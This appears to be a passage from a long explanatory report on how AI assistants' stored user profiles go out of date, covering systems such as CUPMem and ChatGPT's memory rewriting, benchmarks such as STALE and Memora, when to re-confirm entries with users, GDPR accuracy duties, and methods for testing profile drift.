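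At read time, CUPMem identifies the assumptions in a question and checks them against the verdicts, rather than simply passing the most similar entries to the answering model. If somebody asks for a maintenance plan "since Hanna cycles to work every day", CUPMem finds that the assumption no longer holds and blocks it. The model may use archived entries only as history and must base its answer on the active ones.

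### What CUPMem's score shows

CUPMem scored 68.0% on *STALE* with GPT-4o-mini as its language model, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 8.7%. In each cell below, the first figure is for changes in the same attribute, and the second is for changes that spread from another attribute.

| Kind of question | GPT-4o-mini alone | CUPMem | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30% / 9.5% | 91% / 89% | 92% / 69% |
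| Presupposes the old state | 0% / 0% | 78% / 75% | 30% / 14% |
| Practical task | 11% / 1.5% | 32% / 43% | 71% / 55% |

CUPMem did almost as well on changes that spread to other attributes as on changes in the same attribute, which suggests that its search for affected entries works. Its scores were much lower on practical tasks, which are closest to ordinary use. When a question didn't mention the old state, CUPMem applied the new one in only 32% to 43% of cases, far less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

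The reading step may be partly responsible, since it starts from the assumptions in the question, and "How should I get to the office tomorrow?" contains almost none. CUPMem might correctly stop treating cycling as her commute and still not give the answering model the information that her leg is broken. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same entries.

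CUPMem's high scores could also come from doubting old entries too readily. *STALE* includes only cases where something has changed, so an assistant that doubted every old entry would also score well, except on practical tasks, where it has to know what is true now. CUPMem's scores follow this pattern. This doesn't prove that it doubts too readily, but the test can't measure how often it retires an entry that is still true.

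The same researchers built the test, *STALE*, and the system, CUPMem. They say they designed CUPMem's headings independently of the list of topics used to generate *STALE* and fixed them before the evaluation. But one of the 10 areas is weather and environment, which is an odd priority for a personal profile and also a topic in *STALE*. Results from another team's system on *STALE*, or from CUPMem on another team's test, would be better evidence.

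Chao and colleagues call CUPMem a targeted prototype and note that each scenario contains only one change. They did not test repeated changes or gradual drift. If Hanna slowly loses her taste for blunt feedback, no single remark may be strong enough to trigger a verdict. CUPMem also costs about $0.37 for each history of 50 conversations, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

### How ChatGPT rewrites profiles in the background

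OpenAI uses background rewriting, which it calls "dreaming", on a much larger scale. The first version, released in April 2025, supplemented the list of saved memories, and the version announced on 4 June 2026 can work without that list. It draws on many past conversations at once and keeps a prose summary of the user up to date.

An OpenAI FAQ quoted by the technology site Thurrott (2026) lists contradictions as one reason for the change. Its example is two saved memories, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". This is an implicit conflict like those in *STALE*, and none of the simple edits handles it well. Deleting the marathon entry would be wrong if the ankle heals in three weeks, but keeping both entries unchanged could lead an assistant to suggest a 30 km run while the ankle is still sprained. A prose summary could instead record that the user was training for a marathon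 when the injury happened, which stays true however long the ankle takes to heal.

Dreaming is closest to rebuilding from transcripts. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, if a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in their history. OpenAI therefore advises anyone who wants to remove a piece of information to delete it from the original chat and every other source as well. OpenAI does not explain whether each run starts from the conversations or from the previous summary. If it starts from the summary, omissions can accumulate. The help page mentions version history only for the older saved memories, so users may have no way to see what a rewrite of the summary left out.

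OpenAI compared the saved memories of 2024, the 2025 combination of saved memories and early dreaming, and the new 2026 version. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's score for staying current over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. Its score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, and its score for using the person's preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%.

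These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI disclosed little about the tests. It published the three goals, some example conversations and a one-sentence description of each measure. For staying current, it used prompts "where the passage of time materially affects the correct answer or recommendation". In the announcement, OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used, how long the histories were, or whether they came from real users. It also does not say who or what graded the answers, or whether the same language model answered in all three comparisons. If the 2026 system also had a better model, some of the 22.9-point gain may come from that model rather than from dreaming. The scores apply to paying subscribers, and OpenAI gives none for the version it planned for free users.

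The description also limits what the 75.1% can cover. In OpenAI's main example, ChatGPT recommends a takeaway in Singapore to somebody who has already flown home. Time alone makes that entry false, as with Hanna's trip to Lisbon. A system could do well on such prompts and still miss a gradual change in what Hanna wants from a review. And if time matters to the answer in every prompt, the test, like *STALE*, can't show how often the system rewrites an entry that should have stayed the same.

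Anthropic's help pages for its assistant, Claude, described a similar design in late 2025. Claude kept a summary of the user's past chats, refreshed every 24 hours, and a separate memory for each project (a workspace for related chats). OpenAI offers project-only memory as an option. Separate memories are a simple way to split entries by condition. If Hanna kept her job applications in one project and her fiction in another, a request for gentleness about a story would not soften the reviews of her cover letters, whether or not she wanted it to. But the note about her peanut allergy would also stay in the project where she mentioned it.

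## When should the system ask the user again?

The system can base its edits on old conversations, but Hanna could often settle the matter in a few words. When Li and colleagues added one sentence stating a changed preference, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose by 22 points. Each question takes some of her time, though, and she may not know the answer.

### When a question is worth its cost

Before using an entry, the system can follow it, ignore it, or ask Hanna whether it still holds, which is called re-confirmation. As before, $p$ is the probability that the entry is true, and $c$ and $L$ are the costs of wrongly following it and wrongly ignoring it. Without asking, the system faces the smaller of the expected losses $(1-p)c$ and $pL$. A correct answer removes that loss, so if answering costs Hanna $k$, asking is worthwhile when

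$$\min\{(1-p)\,c,\ pL\}>k$$

In the table, $k$ is 1, so a cost of 5 is as bad as answering five short questions. The probabilities come from the earlier calculations, and the costs are illustrative.

| Hanna's request | Entry | $p$ | $c$ | $L$ | Smaller expected loss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe | Allergic to peanuts | 99% | 2 | 2,000 | 0.02 | Leave out peanuts |
| A satay recipe | Allergic to peanuts | 93% | 20 | 2,000 | 1.4 | Ask |
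| A route to the office | Cycles to work | 89% | 5 | 5 | 0.55 | Plan a bike route |
| The same, after she wanted a podcast for the train | Cycles to work | 57% | 5 | 5 | 2.15 | Ask |
| Comments on a wedding speech | Likes blunt feedback | 54% | 6 | 3 | 1.62 | Ask |

The peanut allergy has by far the highest stakes, but the system doesn't need to ask about it for the cake recipe, because Hanna loses almost nothing if the recipe leaves out peanuts. Peanuts are essential to satay, so for that recipe it is worth asking whether she is cooking for herself or for a guest.

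Sometimes giving the user two answers is better than asking a question. If the system gives Hanna both a bike route and a train route, she loses a few seconds reading the one she doesn't need.

An answer can also improve later decisions. If Hanna asks for comments on ten texts before her taste changes again, one question could prevent ten unsuitable reviews. Asking matters most for errors she wouldn't notice. She would correct a wrong route the first time, but she might put up with harsh reviews for months.

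Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to questions with several possible answers. Let $b$ be the system's current belief about what the user wants, $V(b)$ the expected benefit of the best action under that belief, and $b_y$ the belief after the answer $y$. The value of a question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

The system asks the question whose value exceeds the burden of asking it by the most. If no question is worth that burden, the system acts without asking. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action.

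A language model assigns probabilities to the things a user might want, simulates the possible answers to each question, and estimates the probabilities again after each answer. Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

### Four occasions for asking

| Occasion | Example | Main weakness |
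|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | Check every entry twice a year | Most of the entries will not have changed |
| After a life event | Hanna starts a new job | The system has to work out which entries the event affects |
| On a contradiction | "No more brutal honesty, please" | The system has to notice the contradiction |
| Before a costly action | The assistant is about to buy an annual rail pass | Entries that cause only small, repeated harm never come up |

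Rechecking every attribute on a fixed schedule soon produces too many questions. In the pilot by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5's profiles grew to 125 attributes, so checking each one twice a year would take 250 questions.

The formula can instead give each entry its own date. With the two-year half-life assumed earlier and a penalty of 5 for a wrong route, asking Hanna about her commute becomes worthwhile when the probability that the entry is still correct falls below 80%. That happens on 24 January 2027, about 235 days after she last confirmed it. With the penalty assumed for the cake recipe, the question about her allergy would not be due for 50 years.

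Life events justify fewer questions than one might expect. In human ratings collected by Li and colleagues, an event changed a given preference it might affect only about 8% of the time. If Hanna had confirmed her taste for blunt feedback just before starting a new job, the expected loss would be 0.08 × 6, or about 0.5, which is too little to justify asking her again. The new job is a much better reason to ask about her commute.

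A contradiction is a better time to ask, because one question can show whether it reflects a lasting change or just a joke or a bad evening. But the system must first detect the contradiction, and a system that misses as many as LightMem did in *STALE* would rarely ask when it should.

A question disturbs Hanna less just before a costly action, because she is already thinking about the subject. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats timing as part of a question's value and cites Adamczyk and Bailey, who found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. However, a system that asks only before purchases and bookings would never check the entry about blunt feedback.

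The best approach is probably to lower an entry's probability as soon as a relevant event or contradiction occurs, but ask the user only when the system needs the entry. For example, the system doesn't need to ask Hanna whether she still cycles unless she requests another route to work.

### Do assistants ask when they should?

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants ask for missing information when they order food, shop or book travel for 56 invented users. Some tasks involve conditional preferences. For example, one user has said that they can handle high-caffeine coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. Later, the user asks the assistant to order a coffee for a meeting on the 26th but doesn't mention the time. The assistant has to remember the condition and realise that it needs to ask what time the meeting is.

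Models did much worse on such tasks than on ordinary personalised ones.

| Model family | Personalised tasks | Tasks with missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 46.0 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek | 44.1 | 27.8 |
| GLM | 36.4 | 19.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to detect when they have too little information. This is plausible, but a model can also fail by forgetting the condition, or by asking the right question and then ordering the wrong product. Even when given the users' true preferences, Claude scored only 51.2 and DeepSeek 52.7, so asking the user would remove only some of the errors.

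The tasks also differ from re-confirmation. The coffee preference is still true, and the model only has to find out which half applies. With a stale entry, the request may seem complete. *VitaBench 2.0* includes changes that leave no direct trace, such as preferences that end with a pregnancy, but Chen and colleagues don't report separately whether models ask about them.

An assistant could do well on the coffee task by asking about everything, because the expected results concern only the order. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) also counted the attention that questions take from the user in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question took one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking.

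| Most questions allowed per task | Saving in attention cost | Share kept of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

With no limit on questions, the models asked an average of 2.84 per task. Telling them to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%, so a firm limit worked better than an instruction.

The number of questions a model asked was a poor guide to how much they helped. In one set of telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points with only 1.6 questions per task.

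Needless questions seem to bother people more than long ones. Two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they picked one as more tiring, it was the one with the less valuable questions 73.6% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice only 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. But the annotators only read the conversations, which were all simulated, so the study doesn't show how many questions about a profile real users would tolerate in a month.

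Zhang and colleagues also tried their own adaptation of the method by Dong and colleagues, but it reduced neither the number of questions nor their cost, and it slightly lowered the models' scores. Under the same limit on questions, the models made less valuable choices with the method than without it. The formula may be sound but still lead to bad choices if a model estimates the probabilities and costs poorly. The original method might also have done better than this adaptation.

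One method checks each proposed question against a record of what the user has said and blocks the question if the record already contains the answer. Blocking these questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13%, with little effect on the scores. This works within a single session, which is as long as the record lasts. With a profile that is months old, the same rule would block the questions that could reveal an outdated entry. The system should therefore treat an entry as an answer only while the entry is likely enough to be true.

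### What a "yes" is worth

Answers stored in long-running surveys can become outdated, just like entries in a user profile. To save time and avoid recording changes that didn't happen, interviewers often remind people of their previous answer and ask whether it still applies. Sometimes the reminder is accidentally wrong, and people's responses then show how readily they accept false information about themselves.

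*Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) describes an American survey that accidentally reminded 610 people of an outdated answer about welfare payments, although they had since given the opposite one. Only a third corrected it. The researchers didn't know who had really received the payments, so some of the others may have been right not to correct it.

Eggs and Jäckle were able to check this after a similar accident in a German survey. In that survey, 393 households were wrongly told that they had been receiving a benefit at the time of the last interview, although they had reported that it had already ended. The researchers had official records for 354 of these households and found that a large proportion did not correct the false statement. People with a more complicated history of payments were more likely to leave it uncorrected, while signs of carelessness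 elsewhere in the survey did not predict this. Difficulty remembering therefore seems to matter more than carelessness.

To see what this could mean for Hanna, suppose she would say "yes" 95% of the time if she liked blunt feedback and two thirds of the time if she didn't. Starting from 54%, a "yes" would raise the probability that she likes it only to

$$\frac{0.54\times0.95}{0.54\times0.95+0.46\times0.67}\approx 63\%$$

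A "no" would lower the probability to 15%, so it is much stronger evidence. But with the costs in the first table, the system should give blunt feedback only if the probability is above 67%. It would choose gentle feedback after either answer, so the question would be useless. If the answer were fully reliable, the question would be worth asking. The two-thirds figure is pessimistic, since Hanna knows more about her tastes than many people remember about past payments.

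People accept vague entries even more readily. In a classroom demonstration in 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, telling them it was based on a test they had taken. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Almost anybody would say "yes" to "Likes honest feedback", so Hanna's confirmation would add little information.

People may also misjudge their own habits. Showing Hanna the evidence behind an entry may therefore help her answer accurately, but it may also persuade her to accept a conclusion that the system drew from too little evidence. If the evidence is one cover letter, the system should tell her so when it asks.

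### Asking without suggesting the answer

One remedy is to ask for a fresh answer without showing the old entry. In *Is that still the same?*, Jäckle and Eckman (2016) compared this with several kinds of reminder. They interviewed 1,325 people in Germany twice by telephone, a year apart, and could check the answers about employment and unemployment benefits against official records.

| Wording | Example for Hanna | Result |
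|---|---|---|
| Fresh question | "How do you get to work?" | Most reports of change, some of them false |
| Reminder, then a fresh question | "In June you cycled to work. How do you get there now?" | Fewer reports of change, but more than with the other reminders |
| "Still" question | "In June you cycled to work. Is that still the case?" | More accurate than a fresh question when nothing had changed |
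| "Changed" question | "In June you cycled to work. Has that changed?" | Equally accurate here, but confusing in two British studies |

In the British studies, some people said that their situation had changed and then gave the same answer as before. Jäckle and Eckman therefore recommend asking "Is that still the case?" They found no sign that people said "yes" automatically or to shorten the interview. This is more encouraging than the results when people were accidentally given false reminders, perhaps because most of their reminders were correct.

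Overall, answers about change agreed with the records 85.4% of the time, with no significant difference between question wordings. When a job or benefit had started between the interviews, people most often reported having it both times. No wording solved this, partly because many had already given a wrong answer in the first interview.

These results are a good reason to use a "still" question for facts such as a commute. They are less useful for preferences, which have no official record. A fresh question about a preference can't lead Hanna to agree with the old entry, but it can make her preference seem to have changed when it hasn't. People gave their usual answer to the difficult kidney questions about 87% of the time. At that rate, two independent answers from an unchanged person would differ about 23% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13).

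Surveys can combine the advantages of asking a fresh question and reminding people of their previous answer. The interviewer asks the question afresh, and a program compares the new answer with the previous one. The interviewer follows up only if the two differ, to ask whether something has really changed. Jäckle and Eckman note that surveys use this method mainly for amounts such as income, but they did not test it.

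The system could write Hanna a blunt comment and a gentle comment on a paragraph of her speech and ask which is more useful. She would be choosing between two real comments instead of judging a description of herself. If she picks the gentle one, the system could mention that in April she asked for harsh criticism of a cover letter, and ask whether she still wants that for job applications.

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* reports both kinds of evidence. Participants reviewed their profiles one trait at a time while thinking aloud, and ranked three responses to the same situation. An AI system had written one response from the inferred profile, one from the participant's own questionnaire answers, and one with no personal information. Such a ranking can show whether a profile improves responses, even if the participant would have approved almost any description.

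### What review pages leave out

Assistants mostly leave it to users to find mistakes. In ChatGPT, users can open a memory summary, highlight a passage and enter a correction, or tell the assistant in a chat that something is out of date. A "Sources" link may also appear below an answer, showing which past chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to it, and users can mark a source as not relevant.

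These links help with the rules that are hardest to check. If a review of Hanna's story seems too harsh, "Sources" might lead her to the chat about the cover letter, which she would never have found by rereading her profile.

But OpenAI's help page says that the sources may not show every factor behind a response. The summary may also omit details that are "less relevant" or "unsuitable for the summary". Hanna could therefore correct everything she sees and still get answers based on an entry she can't see.

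The option "Don't mention this again" is easy to misunderstand because it reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete the source. It is the wrong way to fix a false entry, since the assistant might stop saying that Hanna likes blunt feedback but keep writing blunt reviews.

The help page doesn't describe any way to see when the user last confirmed a detail, or whether the user stated it or the system inferred it. Without this information, Hanna can't quickly find the entries that most need checking. OpenAI's announcement of the new memory system suggests chatting with the model to learn more about a topic, but the model's explanation may contain new guesses.

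Some users also miss the old list of separate entries. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user says they used the list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change to a summary disruptive. A list is easier to check one entry at a time, while a summary can be easier to keep up to date. Users can switch back to the list where OpenAI offers that option.

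If Hanna opens the summary and changes nothing, the system shouldn't treat that as confirmation. The German households were in a similar position, since nobody asked them directly whether the reminder was correct and they had to object unprompted.

### The legal duty to keep entries accurate

In the EU, the company that runs an assistant has its own duty to correct mistakes. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, "where necessary, kept up to date". The company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for. Under Article 16, Hanna can demand that the company correct inaccurate data about her. She can also have missing information added, for example through a statement.

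The purpose of an entry affects whether it is accurate. If Hanna has stopped cycling to work by October, "Hanna was cycling to work in June" is still correct as a record, but "Hanna cycles to work" is wrong if the assistant uses it to plan her route that month.

Inferred entries are harder to judge, but they are still personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, and that its accuracy depends on the purpose of collecting it. A candidate's wrong answers don't make the script inaccurate, because its purpose is to record what the candidate knew at the time.

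By the same reasoning, a note that the system guessed in April that Hanna might like blunt feedback could be accurate. She has a stronger case for correction if the profile presents the guess as a fact and the assistant uses it to decide how to treat her now. She could also use her right to have incomplete data completed, by asking the company to add "on job applications" to the entry.

Article 5 applies whether or not Hanna complains, so a company can't just wait for her to find every mistake. But "every reasonable step" doesn't mean asking her about every entry, and the GDPR sets no interval for checking. The case for rechecking an entry is stronger when the company has evidence of a change or a mistake could cause serious harm.

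Marking "cycles to work" as past makes the entry accurate, but Article 5(1)(e) also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The company would need a reason to keep Hanna's old commute on file, such as being able to undo a mistaken edit, and that reason weakens with time.

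## How can one test whether a profile still fits the person?

Asking Hanna about an entry checks only that entry. A broader test checks whether the whole profile still predicts what she chooses. This requires held-out labels (choices that were not used to write the profile) that are newer than the profile.

### Freezing a profile and waiting

Suppose a researcher saves a copy of Hanna's profile at the end of April 2026. He also shows her several hundred requests with two possible replies each and records which reply she prefers. In October, he collects a new set of choices in the same way. A language model then predicts both sets from the April profile, from a profile refreshed in October, and from no profile. These invented results show what he might find.

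| What the model reads | Accuracy on April labels | Accuracy on October labels |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 60% | 60% |
| April profile | 78% | 70% |
| October profile | 70% | 78% |

The April profile's accuracy has fallen from 78% to 70%. The model does equally well at both dates without a profile, so the October questions probably weren't harder. The October profile reaches 78%, so Hanna is as predictable as before. Most likely, the April profile no longer fits her as well. It still helps, but its advantage over no profile has shrunk from 18 points to 10.

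In *From Weights to Words* (2026), about 900 people made choices about films or moral dilemmas, and a model described their preferences in words and predicted further choices. Each session took around 10 to 14 minutes, so the study tests whether a description was right that day but can't show how long it stays right.

Labels also go out of date. If the researcher reused the April labels in October, the refreshed profile would score 70% and the old one 78%. He would wrongly conclude that refreshing the profile had made it worse, because it would lose points wherever it correctly predicted a preference of Hanna's that had changed since April.

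For a fair comparison, the same language model has to make all the predictions, because a newer model might do better with any profile. The October profile must not draw on the October test answers. It should also draw on about as much conversation as the April profile, because more evidence alone could make its predictions more accurate.

The researcher can also give the model the April conversations in place of the April profile. If it predicts the October choices well from the conversations but poorly from the profile, the profile left something out. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes the evidence on such losses as mixed. In one study, summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy, while in another, a summary of survey answers gave worse predictions than the full answers.

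### Did Hanna change, or was the profile always wrong?

An accuracy of 70% in October doesn't by itself show that Hanna changed. The profile may have been that inaccurate from the start, or her answers may have become more erratic. To find out, the researcher can ask the same questions twice in April, a few days apart, and twice again in October.

If Hanna gives her usual answer to a two-way question with probability $r$, the chance that two of her answers agree is

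$$A=r^2+(1-r)^2$$

With $r=0.9$, this is 82%. The table shows what the researcher would see under three explanations.

| Explanation | Profile accuracy, April | Profile accuracy, October | Same answer twice in April | Same answer twice in October | Same answer in April and October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual answer changed on one question in seven | 78% | 70% | 82% | 82% | 73% |
| She answers more erratically | 78% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 73% |
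| The profile was always this inaccurate | 70% | 70% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Only the repeated questions in October can show whether she has changed her mind or become more erratic, because her April and October answers agree 73% of the time in either case.

Hanna's 82% would be fairly typical. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a data set of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, some of which they answered again later. Across its 17 test tasks, agreement between people's first and second answers averaged 81.7%. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this human benchmark. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), models given each person's earlier answers reached 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the benchmark.

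But a profile can score higher than Hanna's rate of agreement with herself. Two of her own answers agree only 82% of the time, while a perfect profile would always predict her usual answer and be right 90% of the time. The April profile's 70% in October is therefore 78% of the maximum. Dividing by her agreement rate instead gives 85%, which is too high.

A model can also score high on such tests with little help from the profile. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study in which models that read interviews with people reached 83% of those people's own consistency, while models given only demographic details reached 74%. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), predicting the average answer to each question worked better than using a language model that had read about the person.

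It also helps to compare the profile's predictions with the person's own earlier answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* estimated how much each method could predict of the part of an answer that is specific to both the person and the question. The person's earlier answer to the same question predicted 58% of that part, and the language model predicted 10%. In the example, repeating Hanna's April answers would be right 73% of the time in October, more often than the April profile, so the profile is useful mainly for questions she has never answered.

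### How many choices does the test need?

A fall from 78% to 70% could easily be chance if the researcher collects few labels. Each label is either a correct or an incorrect prediction, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. With $n$ different questions at each date, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22+0.70\times0.30}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3816}{n}}$$

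At the 5% level, the researcher counts a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.08 equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.3816}{0.08^2}\approx470$$

He needs about 470 labels at each date. With 100, he would miss a real fall of this size about three times out of four.

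Repeating the same questions reduces the number. The April profile leads to the same prediction for the same question each time, provided the model has no randomness. It can therefore go from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, only where Hanna's answer has changed. That happens on 27% of the questions in the example. If $d$ is this share, then

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times(d-0.08^2)}{0.08^2}\approx325$$

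If Hanna's answers were less noisy, $d$ would be smaller and the researcher would need even fewer questions. He should leave enough time between the two dates for her to forget her answers, and keep those answers out of the refreshed profile.

If he only wants to know whether the refreshed profile is better, he can compare the two profiles on the October labels alone. Suppose they lead to different predictions on 16% of the questions, with the refreshed profile right on 12% and the old one right on the other 4%. Then about 190 labels are enough.

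Even 190 choices is a lot to ask of one user. At ten seconds each, 325 choices would take Hanna almost an hour at each date, and reading two full replies takes longer than ten seconds. A company could instead ask thousands of users ten questions each. This would show how quickly its profiles go out of date on average, but not whether Hanna's has.

### Watching for a rise in errors

Drift detection avoids a separate test by monitoring prediction errors during ordinary use and raising an alarm when they become more frequent. Suppose the known error rate from April is 22%. At that rate, 200 predictions would produce 44 errors on average, and the system could raise an alarm at 54 or more. This rule catches a rise to 30% about 84% of the time and raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. But over ten separate blocks of 200 predictions, the chance of at least one false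 alarm grows to about 40%.

Changes of topic cause false alarms that more data won't prevent. Suppose the profile gives the wrong prediction for 15% of Hanna's choices about job applications and 40% of those about fiction. In April, 28% of her requests concern fiction, so the overall error rate is 22%. By October she has found a job and 60% of her requests concern fiction, so the error rate rises to 30%. This increase sets off the alarm even though her preferences haven't changed.

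The system can correct for this by measuring the error rate $e_k$ for each topic $k$ in October and weighting it by the topic's share $w_k$ of her requests in April:

$$e_{\text{adjusted}}=\sum_k w_k^{\text{April}}\,e_k^{\text{October}}$$

In this case, the adjusted rate is 0.72 × 15% + 0.28 × 40%, or 22%, so there is no alarm. The correction works only if the topics are narrow enough. If Hanna moves from short stories to poems and the system files both under fiction, the false alarm can return.

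Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem in their kidney study by drawing the features of most fictional patients at random in every session, which kept the mix of questions about the same. A change of topic therefore can't explain why errors rose over time for the least stable participants, although more erratic answers still could.

An assistant also seldom learns whether its prediction was wrong. If Hanna politely accepted a blunt review, the system would count its prediction as correct, even though she might have preferred a gentler one. Occasionally asking her to choose between two replies would give better evidence of her preference.

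### Memora's penalty for outdated information

Memora tests whether memory systems use current information and leave out outdated information. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) simulated ten professionals, such as a software engineer or a researcher, who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly version has almost 2,000 conversations per person. A program records each fact that the person adds, updates or deletes, so the correct answer at any time is known.

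The 600 questions cover three tasks. Remembering means retrieving stored information, such as a project summary. Reasoning means combining several facts, for example to work out how much of a budget is left. Recommending means suggesting something that fits the person's current tastes. Each question has a list of what the answer must include and a list of outdated information it must not use. Three language models judge every item by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed with human judgments 88.3% of the time.

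The researchers combine both lists in a score called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA:

$$\text{FAMA}=\max\bigl(0,\;P-\lambda(1-F)\bigr),\qquad \lambda=\frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{present}}+N_{\text{forget}}}$$

$P$ is the share of required items that the answer includes, and $F$ is the share of outdated items that it avoids. $N_{\text{present}}$ and $N_{\text{forget}}$ are the numbers of required and outdated items.

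Suppose Hanna now takes the train and asks how to get to work. The answer must use the train and must not use the bike, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. A train route alone scores 1, a train route and a bike route together score 0.5, and a bike route alone scores 0. An assistant that doubted everything and gave no route would also score 0, so this scoring avoids a weakness of *STALE*.

The table shows FAMA scores out of 100 for two of the tasks. The last column shows how many points, out of 300, the penalty removed across all three tasks. Each cell gives the figure for the weekly version first, then the quarterly version.

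| System | Remembering | Recommending | Points lost to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 71.8 / 40.8 | 35.0 / 35.0 | 9.1 / 37.9 |
| LangMem | 71.2 / 39.1 | 48.9 / 33.9 | 23.0 / 43.4 |
| Memobase | 43.6 / 15.2 | 68.9 / 45.6 | 23.8 / 31.9 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 / 19.9 | 52.6 / 38.5 | 10.4 / 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 without a memory system | 25.3 / 23.4 | 54.8 / 53.4 | 30.7 / 14.7 |

A-Mem's results are the best argument for the penalty. Without it, A-Mem's total would have stayed at about 118 from the weekly version to the quarterly one, so an ordinary memory test would have found no decline. With the penalty, the total falls from 109 to 81. GPT-5.2 loses fewer points in the quarterly version, but Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the history no longer fitting into what the model can read at once, so it can't repeat outdated information from the parts it didn't read.

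A system can get a low FAMA score because it relies on outdated information or because it finds only part of the relevant information. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong answers for each task. Outdated information caused 16 of the errors in recommending, but incomplete retrieval caused 18 of those in remembering and all 25 in reasoning. *TRACE* (2026), which reuses Memora, reports the accuracy for required and outdated items separately as well as the combined score, so it is easier to see what went wrong.

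The weight $\lambda$ also depends only on the number of items, not on how much harm they could do. An answer that gets nine current facts right but would have a parcel sent to Hanna's old address still scores 0.9. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* instead splits forgetting into five types, such as replaced facts and deliberate deletions. A program checks each answer for specific text, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

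Newer models have not done much better. *When Memory Spans Months*, from Genies, the company where some of the researchers work, reports that four newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, scored 13 to 25 on remembering in the quarterly version when tested on one of the ten simulated people. These scores may reflect how much text the models could read more than how they handle change. Genies also claims that even the strongest systems reach only the low 20s on this task, but A-Mem scored 40.8 in the paper's results.

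Uddin and colleagues argue that real users would be harder to follow than simulated ones because their changes are less explicit. This is plausible, but the number of changes makes Memora unusually demanding. Each simulated person makes about 430 updates and deletions in a quarter, or almost five a day, and real people probably revise what they have told an assistant far less often. Like *DynamicMem*, Memora tests systems that keep updating, so it doesn't show how quickly a frozen profile loses accuracy.

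### Tests on real people

No published study appears to have run the full test on real people. The test would distil a profile or a set of personal rules from someone's conversations, keep it unchanged, and compare it months later with a refreshed profile and with no profile. Several studies do part of the test.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* comes closest to testing whether a profile still fits at a later date. It used survey answers that 500 Dutch people gave before 2023 to write their profiles, then tested the profiles on their 2023 answers. On questions from the survey's regular modules, GPT-5.4 predicted 52.1% of the answers with a profile and 47.8% with no information about the person. With only background details such as age and income, it predicted 50.7%, so the summary of earlier answers added just 1.4 percentage points. The reported comparisons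 include no updated profile, so they don't show how much predictive value the summary had lost with age.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tested frozen descriptions and written decision rules against answers from two dates. The answers came from *Twin-2K-500*, in which people said whether they would buy various products and later answered the same questions again. For 30 people and 20 products, predictions were 62.3% accurate for the earlier answers and 62.6% for the later ones. A drop of eight percentage points would probably have shown up in these 600 cases. But the researchers used the second date mainly to measure how consistent people were, the purchases were hypothetical, and the descriptions came from survey answers, not conversations.

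*Before You Say It* (2026) tests methods for predicting what kind of remark people will make next, including summaries of their everyday conversations. This tests the summaries against later behaviour, but predicting a remark differs from predicting which of two options somebody prefers. *RealCompanion* (2026) uses real conversations from ten people but scores the resulting profiles against reference descriptions. For two of the three systems tested, scores rose clearly with the length of the history. This was partly because longer histories filled more of the reference list, leaving less room for false entries, so the rise doesn't show that the profiles became more accurate.

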